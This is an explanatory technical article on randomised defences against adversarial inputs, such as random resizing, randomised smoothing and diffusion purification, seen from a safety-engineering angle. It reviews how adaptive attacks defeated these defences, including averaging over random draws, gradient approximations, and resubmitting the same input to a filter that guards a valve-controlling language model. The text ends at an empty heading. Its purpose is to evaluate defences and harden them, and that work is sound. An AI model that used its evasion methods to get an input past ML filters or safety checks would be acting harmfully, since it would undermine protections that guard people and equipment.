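# Randomised defences against adversarial inputs in safety-critical systems

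## What a randomised defence is and what safety engineering asks of it

A randomised defence protects a machine-learning model against adversarial inputs by letting chance affect the model's decisions at the time of use. An adversarial input is one that someone has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. An attacker usually finds such a change by working out how the model's output responds to small adjustments, then repeatedly adjusting the input in the direction that most increases the model's error. If the system adds random noise to every image before classifying it, or picks one of several models at random, this search becomes harder because the attacker cannot know in advance exactly which computation will be applied to the input.

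Researchers have proposed randomised defences since at least 2017, mostly for image classifiers, and have tested them mostly on public image datasets. Cars, aircraft and diagnostic systems have to meet a harder standard, because somebody must show before the system goes into use that its rate of dangerous failures will not exceed a small permitted limit. Safety engineers have long experience with parts that fail at random, but an attacker who chooses the input deliberately is a different problem. With a randomised defence, whether the system fails can depend on both the attacker's input and the random noise.

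### Where the chance goes

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial input as a modified version of an ordinary input that stays within a fixed distance of the original and has the same true class, but that the model assigns to a different class. The distance can be the number of changed pixels, the largest change to any one pixel, or the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes).

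The simplest way to randomise a defence is to randomise the input. Some defences resize each image to a random size or pad its edges with zeros at random. Others randomly crop and rescale the image, or add a random amount to every pixel. A defence can also randomise the model. One proposal adds noise to the weights of a trained network, and another trains a pool of networks and draws one at random for each input.

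Another family of defences adds noise to the input and then removes it. A denoiser, a separate model that cleans up noisy images, goes in front of the base classifier (the model that the defence protects). Microsoft's *Denoised smoothing* does this to protect existing classifiers without retraining them. Randomised smoothing is based on classifying many noisy copies of one input and taking a vote.

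Most of these designs depend on a fresh draw, meaning a new random sample for each decision. A system that reuses one fixed sample of noise is deterministic, and an attacker who learns the sample can attack it like any other deterministic model. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. Their attacker knows the whole model, but the system draws new noise for every query after the attacker has committed to a change.

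Sharad and colleagues sorted attackers by what they know. A blackbox attacker has only public information, a graybox attacker knows part of the system (for instance, the model but not the defence), and a whitebox attacker knows everything except the outcome of the random draw. Randomness helped against blackbox and graybox attackers with little loss of accuracy. Whitebox attackers defeated all three randomised defences in the study, including Sharad and colleagues' own, partly by using averaging attacks, which optimise an input over many random draws. More randomness forced these attacks to run longer or make larger changes to the input, so Sharad and colleagues suggest that an application able to limit the attacker's time or distortion might still use such a defence safely. The defence would be safe only while that limit held, and somebody would have to show that it does.

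*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence in use, evaded ten detection methods in early work, then seven of the nine defences that one leading conference accepted in 2018, and then all thirteen defences in a later review. If a defence has survived only the attacks its inventors thought of, that is weak evidence that it works. This is why part of the field turned to defences that come with a proof.

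### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took the vote over noisy copies and proved the tightest possible guarantee for it. Let f be the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return when random noise ε is added to the input x. For an image, x is the list of pixel values, and ε is a list of random numbers of the same length. N(0, σ²I) means that each of those numbers is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The identity matrix, I, expresses the independence and equal spread. The designer sets the noise level σ once and uses it for every input.

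The classifier g is deterministic. For a given image, base classifier and σ, the most probable class is fixed, just as the average height of a population is. But nobody can compute the class probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate them from a random sample, and the estimate can vary from one run to the next.

Now write p_A for the probability of the winning class and p_B for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class for every input closer to x, in Euclidean distance, than

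R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back to a value, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5. The runner-up class has probability at most 1 − p_A, so we can substitute 1 − p_A for p_B. This simplifies the formula to its two-class form, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where R is the certified radius.

The proof assumes that all we know about f is p_A, the winning class's probability at x. Among all classifiers with this p_A, the one whose winning class drops most in probability under a shift of size d has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, the probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). As long as this is above one half, the winning class stays the same. No proof can give a larger radius without more information about f, because f might be that flat-boundary classifier.

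In an invented example, σ is 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p_A is 0.933. The certified radius is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If an attacker shifts the image by 0.25, the winning class keeps a probability of at least Φ(1.0), or 0.84. After a shift of 0.5, it keeps at least Φ(0.5), or 0.69. At 0.75 the lower bound reaches one half and the guarantee ends.

That radius is small. On the scale Cohen and colleagues use, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A distance of 0.75, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a 224-by-224 photograph, changes each value by about half a level. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* points out that certified radii are typically smaller than changes that a person could not see. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so where g is wrong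 about x, it guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the radius.

### Predicting, certifying and abstaining

Cohen and colleagues give separate procedures for prediction and certification. To predict which class g returns, the system runs n noisy copies of the input through f and counts the votes. It returns the leading class if the lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and otherwise abstains. Certification also estimates how far the input can change without changing g's answer. The system picks a candidate class from a small batch of noisy copies, then uses a much larger, separate batch to compute a cautious lower bound on p_A, which goes into the radius formula. If the bound does not exceed one half, the system abstains.

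Both procedures have a parameter α. In certification, α is the certificate failure probability, the upper limit on the chance that sampling error makes the certificate invalid. In prediction, α limits the chance of returning a class other than g(x).

The 0.933 in the example above is such a bound. Suppose the classifier assigns all 100 noisy copies to the same class. The observed share is 100%, but with α at 0.001 the sample only supports a p_A of at least 0.001^(1/100), which is 0.933. If all copies still fall in the same class, the radius grows from 0.75 to 1.23 with 1,000 copies and to about 1.91 with 100,000, so a thousand times the computing gives about two and a half times the radius. If only 60 of the 100 copies had been assigned to that class, the lower bound would have fallen below one half and the system would have abstained.

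In their 2019 experiments, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, using 100,000 noisy copies. Predicting its class from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. At a noise level of 0.25, their smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unattacked photographs. It was right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of all the photographs.

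So a published certified accuracy usually describes a test set that was certified without time pressure. A live system that has time only for the quick vote gets a predicted class for the current input but no certified radius.

Frequent abstention is also a problem. With α at 0.001, the quick vote abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain more often. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can leave the winning class's probability just over one half and its rival's just under, so the system abstains most of the time even though g is still technically robust.

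### The safety engineer's terms

Whether an abstention or a wrong classification matters depends on what the system does next, and safety engineering has terms for describing this. In an invented example, a driverless warehouse truck uses a camera to classify the aisle ahead as clear or blocked ten times a second.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as the truck driving on because its classifier has mistaken a person for an empty aisle. If a classifier mistake instead makes the truck halt in front of an empty aisle, the result is a nuisance rather than a hazard, but accuracy figures count both mistakes equally.

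The failure rate measures how often something goes wrong. Machine-learning papers report it per decision, while safety requirements often state it per hour of operation. At ten decisions a second, the truck makes 36,000 decisions an hour. One dangerous error in 100,000 decisions would be an excellent result on any image benchmark, but for the truck it means an average of 0.36 dangerous errors an hour.

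A safe fallback is what the system does when it cannot rely on its own answer. The truck can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so abstaining is less useful there. Even the truck cannot practically stop at every abstention. If the classifier abstains on 1% of images, it abstains about six times a minute, and a truck that stopped each time would get little work done. The designer will probably let the truck keep driving through isolated abstentions, and an attacker can then try to make the abstentions an attack causes look like these.

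Operating conditions are the circumstances in which someone has shown the system to be safe, such as the lighting, the speed and the amount of dirt on the lens. When the system faces an attacker, these conditions must also include who can alter the input, by how much, and how many times they can try.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that a system meeting that specification is fit for the job. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 is evidence for verification if the specification requires stability within 0.5. Validation must also consider whether a real attacker would keep to changes of that size, which cannot be determined from a theorem about Gaussian noise.

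### Three quantities that look alike

Reports on defences tend to give the average accuracy under attack, which is the share of attacked test inputs that the model still gets right. A safety case also needs the probability of an error in a single decision on a particular input and the probability of at least one error over a period of use, neither of which can be calculated from the average alone.

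An average score under attack does not show whether an attacker can succeed by repeating an input. Suppose, in another invented example, that two systems both score 90% under attack. System A has a 10% chance of error on every input, with a new draw each time. System B is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the rest. Someone who submits any one input to system A twenty times has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of getting at least one error. Repeating an input to system B does not help the attacker, because the result is the same every time.

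If the truck makes 36,000 decisions an hour, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous error, the chance of at least one such error in an hour is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^36,000, or about 30%. This assumes that errors are independent, which is not quite true because the same misleading object stays in view from frame to frame, so errors will come in runs. This makes an hour without any error more likely, but a run of errors is harder to recover from than a single one.

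Quantities with similar names can have different denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares measured robustness with certified accuracy for a classifier of network traffic. Measured robustness is calculated only over samples that the classifier got right before the attack, whereas certified accuracy is calculated over all samples, with both mistakes and abstentions counted as failures. The gap between them reaches 30 percentage points on one dataset. The paper attributes it to a cautious statistical bound computed from only 200 noisy copies, but the different denominators must account for some of it.

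Zargarbashi and colleagues give up the guarantee for each single input in exchange for speed. Their substitute for a certificate limits how often, on average over future inputs, the system approves an answer that an attacker has flipped. On ImageNet, with that limit at 5%, the substitute needed 51 runs of the model per image and approved 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing needed 2,000 runs and approved 70%. They state that the limit is not guaranteed for any particular input, class or subgroup. It therefore gives little assurance about a hazard that arises with one rare class of object, such as a person lying on the warehouse floor.

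*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, calls smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses that require absolute certificates, because up to 0.1% of smoothing's certificates may be false. The figure is fair, but "absolute" is a strange standard because the hardware running the system can also fail. Whether 0.1% is tolerable depends on how many certificates the system issues and what happens when one is false.

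### Evidence of real use

In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, a paper on how rounding errors in computer arithmetic can invalidate certificates, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) wrote that they were "not aware of any certified robustness implementations yet in deployment". Later papers suggest that little has changed. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that significant challenges remain before certified defences can be meaningfully deployed, and warn that the word "guaranteed" may itself create a security risk by shaping what users expect. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification but says it needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. Zargarbashi and colleagues still describe strong certificates of this type as often requiring too much computation to deploy.

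Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing on field hardware in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They replace most of the sampling with an analytic approximation of how the network responds to noise, and report speedups of up to 494 times on two small computers of the kind a robot might carry, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. They did not run the tests on a robot.

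A limited search of research papers and web pages from 2025 and 2026 found no deployed system that relies on certified smoothing. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search did not cover news archives, regulators' records or standards, and a company that used a randomised defence in a security product would have good reason not to disclose it. It does mean that anyone who proposes such a defence for a safety-critical function today has to argue from analysis and testing alone, because there is no public operating record with failure data to correct the argument.

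## Random resizing and diffusion purification under stronger tests

The argument for a randomised defence that has no operating record rests largely on testing it against attacks. For two well-known defences, random resizing and diffusion purification, the first published figures for accuracy under attack were much too high. Later testers used better attacks on the same designs and got far lower figures.

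### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts two random steps in front of an ordinary image classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. The first step resizes the image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels on a side. The second places it at a random position on a canvas of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the rest with zeros. An image of r pixels on a side fits on the canvas in (331 − r + 1)² positions, and adding these up over the 32 sizes gives 12,528 patterns.

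The defence needs no retraining, adds almost no running time and reduces accuracy only slightly. With the random steps, Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, got 97.3% right on 5,000 photographs that it had classified perfectly without them.

The idea was that adversarial inputs are fragile, because an attack tunes each pixel against one exact computation and moving the image by even a pixel or two can spoil the tuning. Xie and colleagues tried three attackers. The first knows nothing about the random steps and attacks the bare classifier. The second knows about them but optimises against a single fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre of the canvas. The third optimises against 21 fixed patterns at once: four image sizes, each placed in the four corners and the centre, plus one image that fills the canvas.

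Each attacker used several methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount in one step. The Carlini–Wagner attack refines a small change over many steps. Against Inception-v3 with the random steps in place, they left these accuracies:

| Method | Random steps unknown | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10 brightness levels per pixel | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
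| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The 32.8% is the lowest figure for this classifier. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who considered all 12,528 patterns would be stronger, but called this "computationally impossible" and said the attack might not converge.

These results already gave reason to think the attacks were too weak. Going from one pattern to 21 lowered the defence's accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack by about 34 points, and nobody had tried 50 or 200 patterns to see whether it would keep falling. FGSM, a crude one-step attack, also did more damage than the more refined Carlini–Wagner attack. This is partly because Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest change that works, and a change that only just works is easy to disrupt. But a many-step attack allowed the same size of change as FGSM should do at least as well as FGSM, and Xie and colleagues did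 not report one.

The defence also came second of 107 entries in a public contest in 2017, when combined with a classifier trained on adversarial inputs. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the same kind of classifier without the random steps. The contest ran every defence against the same pool of 156 attacks, so a high score showed that the defence resisted general-purpose attacks, but not how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

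### Averaging over the random draws

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied it. They assumed a whitebox attacker, who knows everything except which pattern the system will draw. Their averaging attack looks for an input that works well on average over the patterns. If t is one random transformation, T the distribution it comes from, and f(t(x)) the classifier's score for the wrong class that the attacker wants, the attacker maximises

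E_{t∼T} [ f(t(x)) ],

the average score over all transformations. To do this by gradient ascent, the attacker needs the gradient of that average, which tells them how to adjust each pixel. The calculation rests on one identity:

∇ E_{t∼T} [ f(t(x)) ] = E_{t∼T} [ ∇ f(t(x)) ].

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. So the attacker draws a few transformations, computes the gradient through each, averages the results, and adjusts the input slightly in that direction. The attacker then trims the change to keep it within the permitted limit and repeats with new transformations.

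This is why the number of patterns gave so little protection. The error in an averaged gradient depends on how many transformations the attacker draws and how much their gradients differ, and hardly at all on whether there are 12,528 patterns or 12 million. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 60 million as for a city of one million. The 21-pattern attack failed because it used the same 21 patterns at every step, so it found inputs that worked on those patterns and often not on others. Athalye and colleagues describe this as overfitting.

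They ran the averaging attack on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 brightness levels. The test that produced the 32.8% figure allowed 10 levels. They targeted a random wrong class for each photograph and counted an attack as successful only if the defended classifier misclassified the input ten times out of ten. The attack reached its target class every time, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

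The ten-out-of-ten rule matters because the defence makes new random draws each time it runs. A single wrong answer might be luck, and an attacker would soon get one from a defence that fails half the time. If an input produces ten wrong answers in a row, its success hardly depends on the draw.

The attack also needed little computation. Against another randomised defence, stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units inside the network, Athalye and colleagues averaged only ten draws at each step and reduced accuracy to 0% at the same limit. They also reject the reasoning behind "computationally impossible", arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

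### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification came four years after these attacks, and its inventors knew about them. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and image generators use such models to turn pure noise into a picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification. Their method, DiffPure, first adds noise to the suspect image x_a:

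x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original image remains. The system chooses α through the time t*, which says how far to go towards pure noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and most versions add a little new noise at each step as well. An ordinary classifier sees only the cleaned image.

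The noise has to mask the attacker's change without destroying the picture's content. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the standard noise schedule, this keeps about 95% of each pixel's value and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. They limited the attacker's change to 8/255 of the full brightness range, or about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is roughly five times as large.

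They also proved that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. The theorem applies to whole distributions, so it does not guarantee that the system will recover any particular image. It also does not show how hard the defence is to attack.

To attack DiffPure properly, an attacker must compute how each pixel of the original image affects the final classification through the entire cleaning process. At t* = 0.1 and with the step size that Nie and colleagues used, that process takes 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. The normal method, backpropagation, needs the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists two further difficulties, which are the randomness of the process and gradients that shrink to nothing or grow uncontrollably over so many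 steps.

Testers therefore used approximations such as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the purifier normally in the forward pass, but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. Nie and colleagues thought this too weak and used the adjoint method instead, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. Its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. In theory the gradient is exact, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

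With these gradients, Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and averaged over 20 draws. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, DiffPure's accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best competing defence that used the same classifier design and no extra training data. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure's accuracy was 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for the best competing defence.

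Nie and colleagues were careful by the standards of the time. They chose 20 draws after checking that more draws no longer lowered the accuracy. In a few cases, the version of AutoAttack meant for deterministic models lowered accuracy more than the version meant for random ones, and they reported whichever result was worse for DiffPure. In hindsight, the deterministic version's stronger results were a sign that AutoAttack was not handling the randomness well.

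### How the DiffPure figure fell

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, got around the memory problem by having the diffusion model remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. The attacker can backpropagate directly through this shorter version, which fits in memory, and use the resulting image against the full defence. Lee and Kim combined these gradients with projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes many small adjustments and trims the change back to the limit each time.

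The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 8/255. The last row comes from *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier. *ADBM* first re-tests DiffPure with full gradients, recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

| Test | Gradients | Attack | Draws per step | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 20 | 70.64% |
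| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | PGD | 20 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | PGD | 20 | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Full | PGD | Many | 45.83% |

Lee and Kim's two rows use the same attack, limit and number of draws, so better gradients alone lowered accuracy by more than 27 points. The choice of attack also mattered, because AutoAttack with the shortened process still left accuracy at 63.60%. BPDA, which many researchers had considered the strongest test for purifiers, left it at 81.45%.

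The robust accuracy of other purifiers fell further. GDMP, which also uses diffusion, dropped from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and DISCO, which does not, dropped from 47.18% to zero. *DiffAttack* reduced DiffPure to 46.88% using another gradient method. Three groups using different gradient methods have now reached 46% or 47%, so this is probably close to the lowest accuracy this kind of attack can achieve at this perturbation limit.

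These results also show a limit of the advice to add draws until the accuracy stops falling. Nie and colleagues did that, and their accuracy figure was still 24 points too high. If the gradients share a consistent error, averaging more of them reduces the noise but not that error.

### What researchers have found since 2025

Researchers have since tested how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the randomness. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) fixed every random number in the purifier and used the same numbers in the attack and the test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the 8/255 limit, was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under ordinary PGD. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it was 29.5%, compared with 63.7% under BPDA. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had proposed the same kind of test, and Liu and Wei cite its CIFAR-10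 result as 16.8%.

Their measurements explain the gap. Purification moved attacked images further from the clean ones, although it was meant to bring them closer. On CIFAR-10 the typical Euclidean distance rose from about 1.1 to 3.6. Most of that movement came from the random numbers, which accounted for about 170 times as much variance in the output as the choice of input within the attacker's limit. With the random numbers fixed, the purifier shrank a neighbourhood of radius 1.0 to 0.24. Liu and Wei attribute the accuracy that survives their test to this shrinking, since a smaller neighbourhood is less likely to cross a decision boundary.

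Liu and Wei then argue that the averaging attack is also inadequate. It optimises an input against the average of many purifiers, but the system applies only one, so the attack has to transfer from the average to that single purifier. The direction it found had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best direction for the purifier the system used. They therefore treat the extra accuracy as an illusion caused by poor gradients.

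That conclusion depends on what the attacker can know. If the system makes a fresh, unpredictable draw after receiving the input, the attacker cannot target that draw, and the low correlation is a real obstacle. The averaging attack then has the right objective, which is to find the input most likely to succeed across all possible draws, but testers may not have optimised it fully. Liu and Wei's own averaging attack left accuracy at 59.3% on CIFAR-10, while earlier testers had reduced it to about 46% at the same limit, so at least some of their gap reflects a weak attack.

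In a safety case, the 23.7% figure applies to an attacker who knows or controls the random numbers, and the figure of about 46% applies to one who gets a single try against a fresh draw. Neither figure covers an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly.

Both figures also assume that the attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255. DiffBreak, an attack introduced by Kassis and colleagues in 2025, instead makes smooth changes over larger areas of the image, guided by a measure of how similar two images look to a person. Diffusion models are much worse at removing these changes than at removing fine-grained noise. *TARO* (2026) reports that with 20 draws the attack left a DiffPure variant with 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result isn't directly comparable with the 46% because the attacker worked under a different limit. But a real attacker has no reason to respect a benchmark's limit, and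 one who only needs the image to look normal would choose the smooth changes.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a small test of a diffusion purifier in which one attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 left 69% accuracy, while a better attack with half that limit left about 42%. Over 100 steps of the better attack, only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at every step. That figure reflects both improvement in the attack and chance, because each step used new random numbers. The better attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

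Researchers still publish new defences with tests that the history of DiffPure gives readers reason to doubt. *NADD* (2026) uses 20 draws and 512 images, the same numbers as in 2022, to test a purifier that amplifies the noise. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) protects software that tells real voices from synthetic ones. Its test uses BPDA with averaging because full gradients take too much computing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA works well against simple filters, which barely alter a clean image, but poorly against diffusion purifiers, which alter it a lot. If the same is true for sound, the voice detector is weaker than its test suggests.

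Simple noise does no better against an attacker who knows about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With Gaussian noise added, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 12.1% against one who did. Both figures come from fresh draws of the noise. The attacker who knew about the defence averaged over only two draws per step. The test covered only 60 pages, so the uncertainty range for the 12.1% figure is 5% to 20%, but the drop from 39.6% is far larger than that uncertainty.

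### A test procedure

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends first attacking a randomised defence with its randomness fixed. The tester fixes one set of random numbers, which makes the system deterministic, and gives the numbers to the attacker. If the attack still fails, the randomness cannot be the reason, and the attack probably has a fault.

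To find out, the tester can raise the limit on the attacker's changes. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with a different one, so accuracy has to fall to zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, the tester should repair the attack before going on. If it reaches zero, the accuracy at the original limit may be genuine, like the part of DiffPure's accuracy that Liu and Wei trace to squeezing.

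Next, the tester restores the randomness in stages and repeats the attack at each stage. For random resizing, the tester could allow four positions, then all positions at one size, then all sizes. For DiffPure, the tester could randomise the initial noise, then the noise in the denoising steps. A sudden rise in accuracy at one stage shows that the randomness added there weakens the attack.

Xie and colleagues came close to testing their defence against an attacker who averages over its random choices. They reduced the defence to four padding positions, but let the attacker optimise against only three and tested on the fourth. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 70.2%, which they took as evidence that padding works. An attacker who knew the defence would have averaged over all four positions.

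With the full randomness in place, the tester increases the number of draws per step until accuracy stops falling. In an invented example, accuracy under attack is 61% with one draw, 52% with five, 47% with 20, and 46% with both 80 and 320. Stopping at five would have overstated the defence's accuracy by six points. The tester should increase the number of steps in the same way, because noisier gradients need more steps to produce a useful change. A stable result can still be wrong, as it was for DiffPure, so the tester should repeat the test with a different way of computing gradients. Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the full defence where memory allows and through a shortened one where it does not.

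The strength of a test also depends on whether the tester averages gradients or finished adversarial inputs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) overcame thirteen defences, including Mixup Inference, which blends the input with other randomly chosen images, classifies each blend and averages the answers. Averaging the gradients at every step, as in the formula above, lets the tester develop a single input against many blends at once. If the tester instead crafts a separate input for each blend and averages the finished inputs, the result may work against none of the blends.

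Finally, the tester runs each finished input many times on fresh draws and reports how often it succeeds. The average alone does not show whether every input succeeds sometimes or some inputs succeed every time. Athalye and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule roughly separates these cases, but listing the success rate for each input separates them better.

Papers more often report the spread between repeated runs of the whole test, such as Lee and Kim's 46.84% ± 1.44. Their five runs used the same 512 images, so the ± leaves out the uncertainty from testing so few images, which alone is about four percentage points either way.

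Some cheap checks can run alongside all this. Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest a faulty attack:

- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the model beat attacks with it.
- Random guessing finds adversarial inputs that gradients miss.
- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

The procedure takes a lot of computation for a defence like DiffPure. With 200 attack steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw, attacking one image takes 400,000 runs of the diffusion model, not counting the gradient computations. This is why researchers test only 512 images and favour shortcuts. The amount of computation does not reduce the risk to someone who installs the defence, because an attacker may need only one image.

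### Attackers who can prepare offline

Weak testing does the most harm when an attacker can buy, copy or study the product in private and then needs it to fail only once. Such products include a malware scanner on sale to anyone, a driver-assistance camera from a scrapped car, a drone recovered after a crash, and a voice-checking system built on a public model. Sharad and colleagues allowed that randomness might be enough where attackers have to work in real time, but an attacker with their own copy does not have to. Even the two processors and two days in *Keep It Real* come to 96 processor-hours, or less than 200 dollars at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour.

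An attacker with a private copy of the system can also prepare many candidate inputs, test each one thousands of times, and use only the best. Average accuracy under attack doesn't account for this selection because it weights every input equally. In an invented example, a scanner stops 46% of attacked files on average. An attacker makes 200 versions of a malicious file, tests each on 1,000 fresh random draws, and finds one that gets through 990 times. That version has about a 99% chance of getting past the live scanner, but the scanner's maker would estimate 54% from the average. The live scanner's fresh draw does not help much, because the attacker has already tested the file on draws from the same distribution.

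Changing the random seed after delivery has no effect on this attacker, who never needed to know it. Retraining the model or changing the type of randomness might hinder the attack, but only until the attacker obtains the new version. Testers of such a product should therefore give the attacking team the complete system and as much time as a real attacker would have, and score the team on its best input as well as its average one.

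## A security filter that attackers can try again

An attacker who cannot get a private copy of a system may still be able to submit the same input to the live one many times. If the filter randomises afresh for each submission, every repeat is another chance to get through.

An imaginary industrial plant has two filters. A malware scanner checks each file before it reaches the computers that run the pumps. An input filter checks each instruction, with any attached image, before it reaches a language model that can open and close valves. Both filters use randomised smoothing, with fresh random draws for each submission. Blocking a harmless submission is usually a nuisance, while accepting a malicious one is a hazard. An attacker can submit repeatedly and needs only one success.

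*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) cites an earlier finding that many malware writers upload their programs to scanning sites such as VirusTotal and keep modifying them until the scanners miss them. If a filter makes a new random draw for each scan, they might be able to get a program through by resubmitting it unchanged.

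### How the odds change with repetition

Suppose the filter classifies a malicious input correctly with probability p on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. It is then right on all N attempts with probability p^N, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability 1 − p^N.

Voting makes p higher than the accuracy on a single noisy copy, but often not high enough. Suppose the base classifier gets 60% of the noisy copies of a malicious file right, and 100 copies vote. The filter accepts the file if 50 or fewer copies vote to block it, so a tie counts as a failure. The chance of this is

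P(X ≤ 50) = Σ_{k=0}^{50} C(100, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(100−k) ≈ 0.027,

where X is the number of correct votes and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 100. A failure rate of 2.7% looks tolerable in a table of results. But an attacker who submits the file 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.973^100, or about 94%, and has an even chance after only 25 attempts.

The odds depend steeply on how many noisy copies the base classifier gets right:

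| Noisy copies classified correctly | One vote of 100 fails | At least one failure in 10 attempts | At least one failure in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 2.7% | 24% | 94% |
| 55% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |

An attacker can therefore combine a modest change to the file with repeated attempts. A change that lowers the share of copies classified correctly from 70% to 60% leaves the smoothed answer correct, and its effect would barely show in a test that ran each file once. Over 100 attempts, however, it raises the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 0.2% to 94%.

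Adding copies makes the vote more reliable as long as the share of correct copies stays well above one half. With 1,000 copies, the vote fails about once in ten billion attempts when the share is 60%, but about 27% of the time when it is 51%. An attacker who can bring the vote close to even therefore benefits from trying again, however many copies there are.

Reusing the same 100 noise samples every time removes this advantage, because the filter's result for a given file never changes. The chance that a random choice of noise blocks our file is still 97.3%, but the attacker can't improve the odds by sending the file again. Out of 1,000 such files, a filter with fixed noise would accept 27 on average, and would accept those same files every time. With fresh noise for each attempt, about 936 would get through at least once in 100 attempts.

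This comparison holds on average over the choice of noise, but not for every file. If the operator happens to pick noise that fails on a particular file, the filter accepts that file on every attempt, whereas drawing fresh noise for each attempt would have blocked it 97.3% of the time.

### Repetition and fixed noise in experiments

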